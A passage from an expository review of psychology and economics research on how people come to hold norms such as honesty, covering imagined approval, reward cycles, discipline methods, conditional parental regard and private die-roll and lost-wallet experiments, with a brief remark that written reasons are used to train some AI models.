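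Byrnes disagrees here with Deci and Ryan, who treat acting out of pride as introjection and personal endorsement as a fuller form of internalization. He thinks the same reward produces much of both. If he is right, the girl could sincerely say that honesty is one of her deepest values, and imagined approval would still explain why she says it.

Whether she feels rewarded for telling the truth depends largely on what she imagines her approver knows. If she pictures her teacher seeing the whole scene, the teacher is much like Smith's spectator, and only the truth will bring the reward. But she could equally picture her father hearing "half an hour" and beaming, and then the lie would bring it. Nothing in the proposed mechanism makes her choose the better-informed audience. Smith's wish to be praiseworthy would make her choose it, but Byrnes does not include that wish as a separate drive.

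The imagined audience can also change. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately break, the norms of 40-year-olds. He thinks most people who see themselves as rebels are following the norms of someone they admire, perhaps a historical figure or a film character. A girl whose honesty depends on her imagined audience may therefore stop being honest when she comes to admire different people, without deciding that honesty was a mistake.

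### Why people punish those who break norms

People who have made a norm their own often want others to keep it too. Byrnes again explains this by the drive for approval. If the girl's friends admire honesty, they will associate her with honesty when she criticises a liar, and she will enjoy that.

One of his readers objected that this works only if people already see punishment as a sign of someone's values. In a group where nobody had ever punished a liar, the girl would have no reason to expect admiration for punishing one. Neither would anyone else, so nobody would start and there would be no examples to learn from. Approval could sustain punishment, but something else must have started it. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but not why they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

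Byrnes replied with a two-step account. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's push for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth as an enemy. Alice gets angry and punishes Beth, without thinking about approval. Scenes like this are common, so everyone learns that people get angry at anyone who does something they dislike.

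The second step depends on that shared knowledge. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. When Ella lies, Carol gets angry at her, and Doris concludes that Carol must care about honesty too. Carol expects Doris to think this, so the idea of getting angry appeals to Carol. The same process would work if Doris valued baggy jeans instead of honesty, which would explain why people punish harmless violations of norms.

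The reply largely grants the objection, since approval plays no part in the first step. Byrnes also says he has not worked out how a conflict of interests turns a friend into an enemy. Early group life suggests another possible first step. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's description of collective hunting, in which everyone is present when the meat is divided. If one hunter takes too much, the others all get less, so they have a reason to object. Their disapproval could teach the norm to others, even before people had complex language.

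The second step has some support. In *Sociological Science*, Kim cites an argument by Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) that audiences think people who enforce a norm are more sincere in following it, although enforcers are more likely to have broken it in private. If so, criticising liars makes a person look honest even though it is poor evidence of honesty.

### Praise as information

The girl wants praise, but she can also learn from it. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. At first he writes that way only to please his mentor. After he graduates, his mentor stops reading his work, but Allen continues because he now finds clear sentences satisfying. If he had only been maximising praise, the habit should have faded once the praise stopped.

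Ho and colleagues suggest that learners like Allen treat praise as a message about what is worth doing. The girl might conclude from such a message that honesty leads to things she already wants, such as lasting friendships, even if she cannot yet see how. Or she might take on her father's preference, so that honesty becomes rewarding in itself. The team thinks evolution could have favoured the second change because parents and other successful adults often have tastes worth copying. For example, a child might come to enjoy avocados after seeing healthy adults enjoy them.

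People who give praise as a message can badly mislead a learner who only wants more of it. Suppose a dog called Fido gets a biscuit for each step along the path to the house and nothing for a step back. The house is four steps away, each biscuit is worth 1, and Fido values each later step at nine tenths of the one before:

walking straight to the house = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 ≈ 3.4

pacing forward and back for ever = 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.3

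A dog that gets a biscuit for each step toward the door, and wants as many biscuits as possible, will pace back and forth and never go in. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. The owner could prevent it by giving biscuits only at the door or by punishing steps back heavily enough.

The girl's father could also create a cycle. Suppose he has come to take her honesty for granted and reacts only when she fibs and then confesses. If the scolding counts as −4 and the praise for confessing as +10, a fib followed by a confession scores 6, while a plain true answer scores 0. A child who understood what her father meant would just tell the truth, but one who maximised praise would fib every evening in order to confess.

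Ho, Cushman and colleagues looked for such cycles in how people teach in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They asked 39 adults to help train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house without entering the garden. After each dog made one move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The participants also said which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to no feedback. Based on those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one cycle that a reward-seeking dog would exploit.

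Because each dog moved only once, the participants never saw a cycle happen. In other experiments, Ho and colleagues report in *Social is special*, some dogs learned to run back for more rewards, and people kept rewarding them in ways the dogs could exploit. This makes it less likely that people simply overlooked the cycles. But the evidence that they were sending messages about correct actions is more mixed than the headline figure suggests. Only 15 of the 39 participants clearly rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither theory had predicted.

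These experiments concern teachers, and there is less evidence about learners. But in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. They conclude that people interpret punishment as a signal and do not respond only to how much it hurts.

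A learner who interprets praise has an advantage when her teacher makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues model such a learner with Bayes's rule, which in the girl's case says:

chance that he wants honesty, after his praise ∝ chance of that praise if he wants honesty × chance that he wants honesty, before it

Suppose the daughter thinks her father is equally likely to want honest answers or just large numbers. He mistakes the neighbour's piano for hers, so he believes her when she falsely claims half an hour of practice, and he praises her. If she assumed he knew the truth, she might think a father who wanted honesty would praise her only 10% of the time, against 90% for one who wanted large numbers. The chance that he wants honesty would then fall from 50% to 10%. But if she realises that he believed her, she would expect either father to praise her 90% of the time, and the chance stays at 50%.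 His mistake therefore need not push her towards valuing appearances, whereas it did push the learner in the first section, who only fitted her rewards.

But knowing what her father wants is different from wanting it. She might understand him well enough to know exactly when a lie would succeed, and still feel no more bound by his rule than Kelly's scholar does by the customs of Sparta. The Bayesian learner in the model acts on what it infers only because the researchers specified that it would. A person needs a motive to do so, such as trust in the teacher's judgement, a wish to be like him, or a wish for his approval.

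### When the approver changes his mind

The theories come apart if the girl's father stops caring. Suppose that when she is fifteen he laughs at her scruples and says everybody exaggerates how long they practise. Nobody will check what she says, and a larger number would please him. The theories imply roughly the following:

| What has kept her truthful | What she does now |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Gives the larger number |
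| Identification with her father | Probably relaxes, since he no longer expects honesty of her |
| Introjection | Stays truthful for a while out of guilt, but is glad of the excuse to stop |
| Imagined approval | Stays truthful if she can picture someone else she admires approving |
| A belief, taken from his praise, that honesty pays | Has second thoughts, unless she has since seen the benefits herself |
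| Smith's impartial spectator | Stays truthful, because her father is not impartial |
| Internalization in Kelman's sense, or integration | Stays truthful while her other values support it |
| A preference for honesty itself | Stays truthful |

The last two rows describe norm-holding, and Smith's spectator comes close to it. She cannot please the spectator just by looking honest, and its standards stay the same when her father's change, though some readers would still call it an imagined audience. Compliance is plain approval-seeking. Introjection and imagined approval can look like norm-holding for years, as long as the people she admires keep the same values.

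Byrnes's theory leaves room for the girl to hold a norm as her own. Imagined approval, like real praise, could lead her to want to be truthful without thinking about how it makes her look. But he thinks the brain unlearns desires that stop bringing reward, so even a sincere wish to tell the truth would need some continuing reward, and imagined approval is an obvious source. Kelly points out that a norm's motivating force may come from older emotions or drives without making the resulting motive any less distinctive. So she could want honesty for its own sake and still slowly lose that wish if she could no longer imagine anyone, including herself, thinking well of her for it.

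## Which kinds of approval and discipline lead children to keep a rule when alone?

To teach the girl to report her practice honestly, her father could threaten to stop her lessons if she lies, explain why her teacher needs a true figure, pay her for honest answers, or be warmer on evenings when she is honest. Any of these might lead her to tell the truth while he is listening. Psychologists have compared such methods since the 1960s. In the most useful studies, they then left the children alone, or stopped the rewards, to see what the children did.

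### Mild and severe threats

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) tested 22 children aged about four at Harvard's preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter put the child's second favourite on a table, said he did not want the child to play with it, and left for ten minutes. The mild threat was that he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. The severe threat was that he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child heard both threats, about 45 days apart, and half of them heard the mild one first.

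No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat. But when the children ranked the toys again, 8 of the 22 liked it less after the mild threat. After the severe threat, none liked it less and 14 liked it more. The severe threat probably did not cause that rise, because 7 of 11 children also came to like the toy more when the experimenter made no threat and took it away with him.

Aronson and Carlsmith explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A child who obeys a severe threat knows why he is not playing with a toy he likes, but a child who obeys a mild one has no such obvious reason, so he decides that the toy is not much fun. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, instead connects the experiment with self-perception, the idea that people work out what they like partly by noticing what they do.

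All the children obeyed, so the experiment shows a change in what they liked but gives little evidence of how well they would keep a rule. The change may also have been brief. About 45 days after their first threat, 5 of the 11 children who had heard the mild threat still ranked the toy lower, compared with 2 of the 11 who had heard the severe one. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

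In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, Freedman (1965) forbade schoolboys to play with a battery-powered robot, using a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later the boys could play with the robot again, this time under no threat. About a third of those who had resisted under the mild threat now played with it, compared with at least two-thirds of those who had resisted under the severe one. Other boys had also obeyed, but with the experimenter in the room during the first session, and for them the severity of the threat made little difference to what they did weeks later. On the dissonance account, the adult's presence gave these boys a good enough reason to obey, so they did not need to find one of their own.

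In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Mark Lepper, the effect carried over to honesty. Children who had resisted a toy under a mild threat were less likely, three weeks later, to falsify their scores in a game than children who had resisted under a severe threat. Similarly, if the girl's father threatens to sell the piano, she will know that she is telling the truth to keep it, and that reason will disappear whenever he cannot check.

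These experiments are old and small, and their usual explanation, cognitive dissonance, has recently lost support. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication of another classic dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories, with nearly 4,900 participants. Students wrote an essay in favour of a policy they opposed. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their minds more than those who did not, but the two groups ended up with similar opinions. Freedman's result could still be right, since adults writing essays are very different from children threatened over a toy. But relying on it would be unwise without a large modern replication.

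A mild threat also has to work the first time. If the girl lies despite her father's mild warning, dissonance gives her a reason to decide that lying about practice is not so bad.

### Giving a reason

The developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three kinds of discipline. In power assertion, a parent uses threats, physical punishment or the loss of privileges. In love withdrawal, the parent turns cold or refuses to speak. In induction, the parent explains how the child's conduct affects somebody else. For example, the girl's father might tell her that her teacher uses the practice diary to choose pieces, and that a false entry will waste the teacher's time.

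Hoffman thought a parent needs to apply some pressure, or the child will not listen. With too much pressure, the child becomes frightened or angry and thinks mainly about her own predicament. A good explanation turns her attention to the person she has harmed, so that she feels sorry for that person and guilty about what she did. Later she remembers the idea better than who told it to her, and it comes to feel like her own. His account depends on the child already having sympathy for others. If a girl does not mind wasting her teacher's time, her father's explanation will teach her only that he disapproves.

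Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared the parents of American seventh-graders in 1967. Among middle-class families, children whose parents often used explanation tended to show more guilt after wrongdoing and more consideration for others, while children whose parents often asserted power tended to show less of both. Love withdrawal had few links with guilt or consideration. Among working-class families, they found little connection between discipline and moral development. They measured guilt by asking children to finish stories, which is a weak guide to what a child does alone.

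Studies of physical punishment have similar results. In 2002 Elizabeth Gershoff combined 15 studies and found that children whose parents used more physical punishment scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on measures of moral internalization. Almost all of this evidence is correlational, and parents may hit more often because their children break more rules.

Ross Parke avoided this problem in 1969 by assigning young schoolboys to different kinds of punishment. When a boy reached for a forbidden toy, a buzzer sounded, loudly for some boys and softly for others. Some boys also heard a reason, such as that the toy might break. Parke then left each boy alone with the toys. Boys who had heard a reason touched them less, and the buzzer's loudness made much less difference to them. Among boys who had heard no reason, the louder buzzer worked better. That last result seems to conflict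 with Freedman's forbidden-toy experiments, but Parke tested the boys soon afterwards, when they may still have feared the buzzer, whereas Freedman waited for weeks and removed the threat.

In 1994, Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow proposed an explanation for such mixed results. They argued that a child has to perceive her parent's message correctly and then accept it. In their account, clear, consistent and repeated messages help her to perceive the rule. She is more likely to accept it if she thinks her parent is being fair, if she cares about the relationship, and if she does not feel that the rule threatens her independence.

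The girl could fail at either step. If her father says "well done" when she truthfully reports forty minutes, she might conclude that he likes large numbers. Or she might understand that he wants honesty but see no reason to take the rule seriously, because she has heard him lie to his boss about being ill. The same method can help with one step and harm the other. If he shouts, she will realise that the rule matters to him, but she may resent him too much to adopt it.

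Grusec and Goodnow's account is hard to refute because so many things can affect each step that almost any finding could fit it. But it does help explain why reasoning with a child does not always work better than punishment. A three-year-old who cannot follow an explanation will not get past the first step, but might with a short, firm "no".

### Eager and grudging obedience

*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months of age. Mothers asked their children to tidy up a large heap of toys in one task and told them not to touch attractive toys on a nearby shelf in another. Observers coded the children's behavior in each half-minute. A child showed committed compliance if she tidied eagerly and moved on to the next pile unprompted, or if she looked at the shelf, said something like "no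 touch" and turned away. She showed situational compliance if she tidied half-heartedly and only after reminders, or if she let go of a forbidden toy but soon went back to it.

The researchers then watched the children without their mothers. At 33 and 45 months, each child had five minutes alone to finish the tidying. At all four ages, the children also spent eight minutes unsupervised near the forbidden toys. Children who showed more committed compliance with their mothers kept the rule better alone in both settings. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on it scored 0.37 standard deviations higher alone for tidying and 0.26 higher for the forbidden toys. Situational compliance did not predict tidying alone, but children who scored one standard deviation higher on it near the forbidden toys scored 0.24 standard deviations lower there when alone. These figures control for the child's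 sex and how forcefully the mother used her power.

The links held within each kind of task but hardly at all between them, so children who tidied eagerly were not especially good at leaving the forbidden toys alone. Children also accepted prohibitions far more easily. By 45 months, they showed committed compliance 85% of the time when their mothers had forbidden something, but only 29% of the time when they had to tidy up. A girl who willingly obeys the rule against lying may still need reminders to practise.

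In the first section's table, the girl gives the same answer when her father is listening, whatever her motive. Kochanska and colleagues' results suggest that he could learn something about her motive from how she gives it. If she volunteers "only ten minutes today" before he asks, that is better evidence that she cares about being honest than a true answer he has to press her for. But those results come from toddlers, who are poor at pretending. An older girl who wants to look honest could learn that volunteering the truth impresses her father, and do it whenever he already knows the answer.

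Committed compliance also describes the child, so it does not tell parents how to produce it. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, Kochanska and Aksan found that it predicted rule-keeping from toddlerhood to preschool age. On some measures, so did the amount of good mood that mother and child shared. In *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, Kochanska proposed that willing obedience leads children to see themselves as good, and that this self-image then guides what they do. In a sample of 74 children, the data fitted this idea for prohibitions, but only among boys. With so few children, that result could be due to chance, and eager obedience at 14 months may just be an early sign of the disposition that later leads a child to keep rules when alone.

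### Paying children and praising them

Rewarding good conduct can make it less common once the rewards stop. In 1973 Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew to win a "Good Player" certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom without promising a reward. Children who had drawn to win the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the certificate as a surprise. Since the surprise certificate didn't reduce drawing, the reduction in the first group seems to have come from drawing in order to get a certificate.

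*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments of this kind. The main measure was whether people returned to an activity when they were free to do something else and no longer expected a reward. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means rewarded people returned to the activity less.

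| What people received | Effect on returning to the activity |
|---|---|
| A reward for taking part | −0.40 |
| A reward for finishing | −0.36 |
| A reward for doing well | −0.28 |
| A tangible reward they had not expected | 0.01 |
| Praise: all participants | 0.33 |
| Praise: college students | 0.43 |
| Praise: children | 0.11 |
| Praise that gave information | 0.66 |
| Praise that put pressure on them | −0.44 |

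The effect of praise on children is too small to distinguish from zero. The last two rows come from only five studies, but the gap between them is large. "You told me ten minutes even though you were embarrassed about it" tells the girl what she did well. "Good, that's what I expect from you" praises the same answer but also reminds her that her father is checking up on her.

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce had pooled many of the same experiments and concluded that rewards do little harm. Deci and colleagues objected that this review had mixed interesting tasks with boring ones, which would hide the damage because people cannot lose interest in a task that never interested them. The dispute matters for the girl because admitting to ten minutes of practice is not fun. Experiments on drawing and puzzles show how rewards affect enjoyment, but rewards may affect following a norm differently.

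Experiments on helping are closer to the case of honesty. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested 36 toddlers. An adult at a desk dropped things such as pens and could not reach them. When they picked these up, twelve of the toddlers got a cube that jingled when dropped into a machine, and the adult told them, "For this, you get a cube." Another twelve got thanks and praise, and the last twelve got no response. After a child had helped five times, the adult stopped all rewards and praise, and an assistant brought in an attractive musical toy that the child had to leave to help. The toddlers who had received cubes now helped 53% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had received praise and 89% for those who had received nothing.

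The learning rule from the first section does not predict this. Suppose a toddler values helping itself at 6 units and a cube adds 4. With a learning rate of 0.2, five cubes raise her estimate of helping from 6 to about 8.7. When the cubes stop, the estimate falls back towards 6 but never below it, so she should help at least as often as a toddler who never got a cube. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the reward makes a child see helping as merely a means to something better. She may have taken "For this, you get a cube" to mean that picking up pens is a job people do for pay. Or she may just have been annoyed that the adult had stopped giving her cubes.

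The praised toddlers helped no more than those the adult ignored, but not clearly less either. Praise may have made little difference because toddlers already tend to help without it. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) describes earlier experiments in which toddlers helped whether or not anyone watched or thanked them, and even when the other person had not noticed needing help. Engelmann and colleagues' sticker experiment suggested that an audience may begin to matter by age five.

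Warneken and Tomasello's result needs confirming because each group had only twelve children. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing*, found that three-year-olds who had received material rewards for sharing equally were later less willing to share at a cost to themselves. However, Tomasello worked on both studies. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the helping experiment with four-year-olds, and none of the children who had received rewards stopped helping. That does not settle the matter, because only two of the twelve toddlers who had received cubes in the original experiment stopped helping completely, while the rest helped less often.

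### Affection that depends on performance

Many parents are more affectionate when a child does what they want, which psychologists call conditional regard. In *Emotional Costs of Conditional Regard*, Assor, Roth and Deci (2004) asked 110 university students how far their parents' affection had depended on their studying hard, helping others, hiding fear and anger, or doing well at sport. Students who remembered this affection as more conditional felt a stronger inner compulsion to do these things, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also did most of these things slightly more often, with correlations of up to 0.32, but there was almost no link with how hard they studied. They also tended to agree more strongly that their satisfaction after a success soon faded, though some of these correlations were close to zero.

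Haines and Schutte (2022), in *Parental conditional regard*, combined 31 samples with a total of 11,404 children, adolescents and young adults. Some of the studies had asked separately about parents who gave extra warmth after success and parents who withdrew it after failure:

| Correlation with | Extra warmth after success | Less warmth after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner compulsion to comply | 0.33 | 0.20 |
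| Self-esteem that depends on success | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Closeness to parents, friends and partners | −0.22 | −0.27 |

Only the differences in the first and third rows are statistically reliable, and the figures for depression are based on three estimates in each column. Even so, warm approval does not appear harmless, because it had a stronger link than cold disapproval with inner compulsion, which the previous section called introjection.

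Conditional affection may still lead children to keep rules in private, since introjected guilt can have that effect, but it seems to worsen their reasons for keeping them. In *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard*, Guy Roth found that students who remembered conditional affection tended to help others for the sake of their own self-image. Students whose parents had explained things and respected their point of view tended to help for the other person's sake. Roth, Assor and colleagues (2009), in *The emotional and academic consequences of parental conditional regard*, found something similar about schoolwork in two samples of Israeli ninth-graders (169 and 156 students). Students whose parents showed extra warmth for success tended to work for grades, while withdrawn warmth was associated with resentment and giving up. Students whose parents supported their independence tended to work out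 of interest.

### Do these methods cause the difference?

In most studies of conditional regard, the same person describes both her upbringing and her feelings, so an unhappy student may remember her parents as colder than they were. Children also affect their parents. Haines and Schutte point out that a child with signs of depression may provoke the treatment that researchers then blame for the depression.

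Shared genes are another possible explanation. An anxious, perfectionist father may be warm only when his daughter succeeds, and also pass on genes that make her anxious and perfectionist. Assor and colleagues also found that mothers who remembered conditional affection from their own parents tended to have daughters who said their mothers treated them the same way. The correlation was 0.36 for grandfathers and 0.21 for grandmothers. The researchers took this to mean that each generation learns the practice from the one before, but inherited temperament could produce the same correlations.

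Temperament also matters to whether children keep rules when alone. *Inhibitory Control in Young Children and Its Role in Emerging Internalization* reports that children who were better at holding back an impulse kept more rules when alone, including in games that tempted them to cheat. In Kochanska and colleagues' study of toddlers, the more fearful children were more willing to obey prohibitions but no more willing to tidy up. The best method of discipline may therefore depend partly on the child. In other work from the 1990s, Kochanska found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful children, while a secure and responsive relationship with their mothers was the better predictor for fearless children.

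Comparing siblings removes some of these difficulties, because they have the same parents. Eradus, Leijten and colleagues note in *Parental Differential Warmth, Hostility, and Sibling Differences in Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior* that siblings whose parents treat them differently also differ in how well adjusted they are. But ordinary siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so their genes could explain both differences. In 2004 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues studied 565 pairs of five-year-old identical twins and found that the twin towards whom the mother was more negative and less warm had more behaviour problems. Genes cannot explain that difference, but one twin may have become more difficult for some other reason and worn out the mother's patience. Behaviour problems also include much more than breaking a rule when alone.

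Random assignment deals with all these objections, so the experiments on threats, explanations and rewards are stronger evidence than their size alone would suggest. But they tested only a few minutes of treatment by a near-stranger. A father's methods work over years, and experimenters can't assign children to fathers.

### What this implies for a reward scheme

The findings on conditional affection are the least secure as claims about cause, and those on expected rewards are the best supported, though mostly for enjoyment. Restated as features of a reward scheme, they look like this:

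| Feature | In the girl's case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme does not pay for what the learner already does willingly | Her father offers no treats for honest answers | Strong for interest in an activity, thinner for good conduct |
| Reasons accompany rewards and rebukes, and concern effects on others | He explains how her teacher uses the diary | Short experiments, plus correlations over years |
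| Praise describes what was good and does not press for more | He says what was hard about telling the truth | A few experiments; little average benefit of praise for children |
| Pressure is only just enough, and the learner sometimes keeps the rule unwatched | He says a lie would annoy him, then leaves her to fill in the diary | Small, old experiments with a doubtful explanation |
| Basic goodwill does not depend on each result | He is as affectionate after ten minutes as after thirty | Correlations only |

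Most of these features affect what the child takes the reward to mean, which matters more than its size. A supervisor who can send only a score could make it smaller, or withhold it when the learner already behaves well. But the supervisor cannot use a score to explain why honesty matters, or to reassure the learner that it will still be cared about after it misbehaves. That requires another channel, such as the written reasons that developers now use to train some AI models.

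## How much good conduct survives when nobody can find out?

The girl's father learns little about her motive when she answers truthfully on evenings he has heard her practise. He would learn more from her answers on evenings when he was out, but he cannot check those. Researchers who study adults have the same problem, because they cannot directly observe how people behave when nobody is watching.

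### Private die rolls

The most widely used solution comes from an experiment that the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, which decides how much money she gets. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but a large group of honest people would report each number about equally often.

Suppose 600 people each roll a die once, and only a six wins a prize. About 100 of them should roll a six, and luck will rarely shift that number by more than 20. If 200 people report a six, about 100 of the 500 who rolled something else, or one in five, must have lied. But about half of the people who claim a six did roll one, so the researchers can't tell who lied.

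In the original experiment, participants earned the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six earned nothing. Only about 6% reported a six, when honest reporting would have given 17%. If nobody lied in order to earn nothing, about 39% were honest whatever they rolled. About 35% claimed a five, the most profitable number, and 27% claimed a four. Both are well above 17%, so some people lied but did not claim the number that paid most. They may have thought a four looked less suspicious, or they may have felt less bad about a smaller lie.

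Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, including children, bankers and nuns. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the best report in a typical experiment pays $1, honest people would average 50 cents, and the participants averaged about 62. Many small lies and a few large ones can produce the same average, so this does not mean that three-quarters of the participants were honest. Honesty also held up well when researchers made the payments 500 times larger or asked people to report up to 50 times.

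### Being honest and seeming honest

People might give up this money because they dislike lying, dislike looking like liars, or copy what they think others do. Abeler and colleagues modeled these explanations mathematically and ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to choose between them.

In one experiment, participants drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws paid well, and then reported what they had drawn. Someone who cares only about being honest should find lying equally unpleasant in both cases, but the odds affect how suspicious a claimed win looks. Suppose one in five people with a losing draw claims to have won. When wins are rare, 100 people will make 10 true claims and 18 false ones, so an onlooker would doubt most of the claims. When wins are common, they will make 60 true claims and 8 false ones, so an onlooker would have little reason to suspect a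 liar. The share of people who lied was almost 30 percentage points higher when wins were common.

In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could look up the true result afterwards. People lied less than when the draw was private. The researchers could not connect a lie with a particular person, so participants were unlikely to be afraid of missing out on future experiments. They seem to have minded that somebody would know for certain that a lie had been told.

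So people care about seeming honest, but they also appear to care about being honest. Models in which people care only about their reputation for truthfulness fit the 90 studies badly. These models often predict that everyone will give the same report, since what a person really drew no longer matters to her, but this never happened in the studies. Copying does not explain the results either. The researchers shifted participants' beliefs about how often others claimed to win, by more than 20 percentage points, with no clear effect on what participants reported.

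Only two of the models passed all the tests, and both combine the two motives. In a simple version of one, a person who lies feels a fixed amount of discomfort, plus a further amount that grows with the probability an onlooker would assign to her having lied. Both effects have to be fairly large for the model to match the data. In this report's first table, the average person belongs partly in the left-hand column and partly in the other two.

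### Paying to avoid being asked

Giving to strangers shows a similar mixture. In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to share with a stranger, who has to accept the decision. The average gift is usually between 20% and 30% of the money, which looks like concern for the stranger.

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave students $10 to divide between themselves and a recipient. After the students had decided, but before the recipients had heard about the game, the researchers unexpectedly offered each student $9 to leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the money. A selfish student would do better to stay and keep $10, and a student who cared about the recipient could stay, keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 20 of the 61 students took the offer, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give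 something.

The researchers explain this with a simple formula:

satisfaction = money kept − sensitivity × gap between what the recipient expects and what she gets

Suppose a student thinks the recipient expects $5, and her sensitivity is 0.5. Keeping all $10 gives her 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and an equal split gives her 5. Leaving gives her 9, because the recipient then knows nothing about the money and so doesn't expect any. The formula includes no concern for the recipient's welfare, and it predicts that anyone with a sensitivity above 0.2 will leave. About two-thirds of the students stayed, so they must either have cared very little about what the recipient expected or have wanted the recipient to have some of the money.

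In a private version of the game, the researchers added any gift to the recipient's pay for an earlier task without saying who had decided on it. Only 1 of 24 students paid to leave, which makes it unlikely that students had left the ordinary game just to escape a difficult choice, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Thirteen of the 24 still gave something. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game run alongside it, but with so few students that gap could be due to chance. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, also tested a version in which recipients did not know they were in an experiment, and found little difference in giving.

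A good deal of generosity survives when the recipient cannot know about it, but many people who give would rather not have been given the chance. Klinowski cites an estimate, based mostly on dictator games, that about half of sharing is reluctant. A 1973 telephone experiment found the same thing. A caller whose voice suggested that he was Black pretended to have dialled a wrong number with his last coin, and asked white Americans to ring a garage for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if he got as far as asking, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. Similarly, if the girl answers truthfully but keeps out of her father's way on bad evenings, she may care more about not disappointing him than about his knowing the truth.

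### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested people who, unlike students in a laboratory, did not know they were being studied. Their assistants took 17,303 wallets to the front desks of banks, museums, hotels, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street and was in a hurry, then left it with the employee. The wallets were transparent and contained a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. The researchers then waited to see whether anyone wrote to the owner.

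Employees reported 40% of the wallets that had no money in them and 51% of those that contained about $13. In three countries, the researchers also tried a larger sum:

| Money in the wallet (US, UK and Poland) | Share reported |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

When the researchers asked people to predict the American results, only 18% of the public and 29% of leading academic economists correctly said that the share would rise with the money. On average, the public expected it to fall from 73% to 55%, and the economists also expected it to be lowest for the largest sum.

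Fear of getting caught does not explain well why people were more likely to report a lost wallet when it held more money. Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences between American states' lost-property laws had little effect on this pattern. Employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than one without, and since a key is useful only to its owner, they must have cared somewhat about that person. But concern for the owner does not easily explain why the money had such a large effect. Cohn and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to "theft aversion", a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. People surveyed said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

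The wallet study came close to testing secret conduct, but the man who handed over each wallet knew where he had left it and could have come back to ask. Employees who ignored an empty wallet may also have just been busy, so it is unclear what their inaction shows. Counting only emails to the owner may also miss some honest people. A replication in China, quoted in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), also counted the wallets that researchers could recover, and found much more honesty that way. But an employee who still had the wallet may have been keeping it safe for its owner or may have forgotten about it. Some of the original team criticised the replication in reply.

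### Pictures of eyes

Some researchers have instead added a fake audience. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put a photocopied picture above the honesty box in a university coffee room, alternating each week between flowers and a pair of eyes. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. If the pictures of eyes caused the increase, much of what looks like private honesty might be a reaction to feeling watched.

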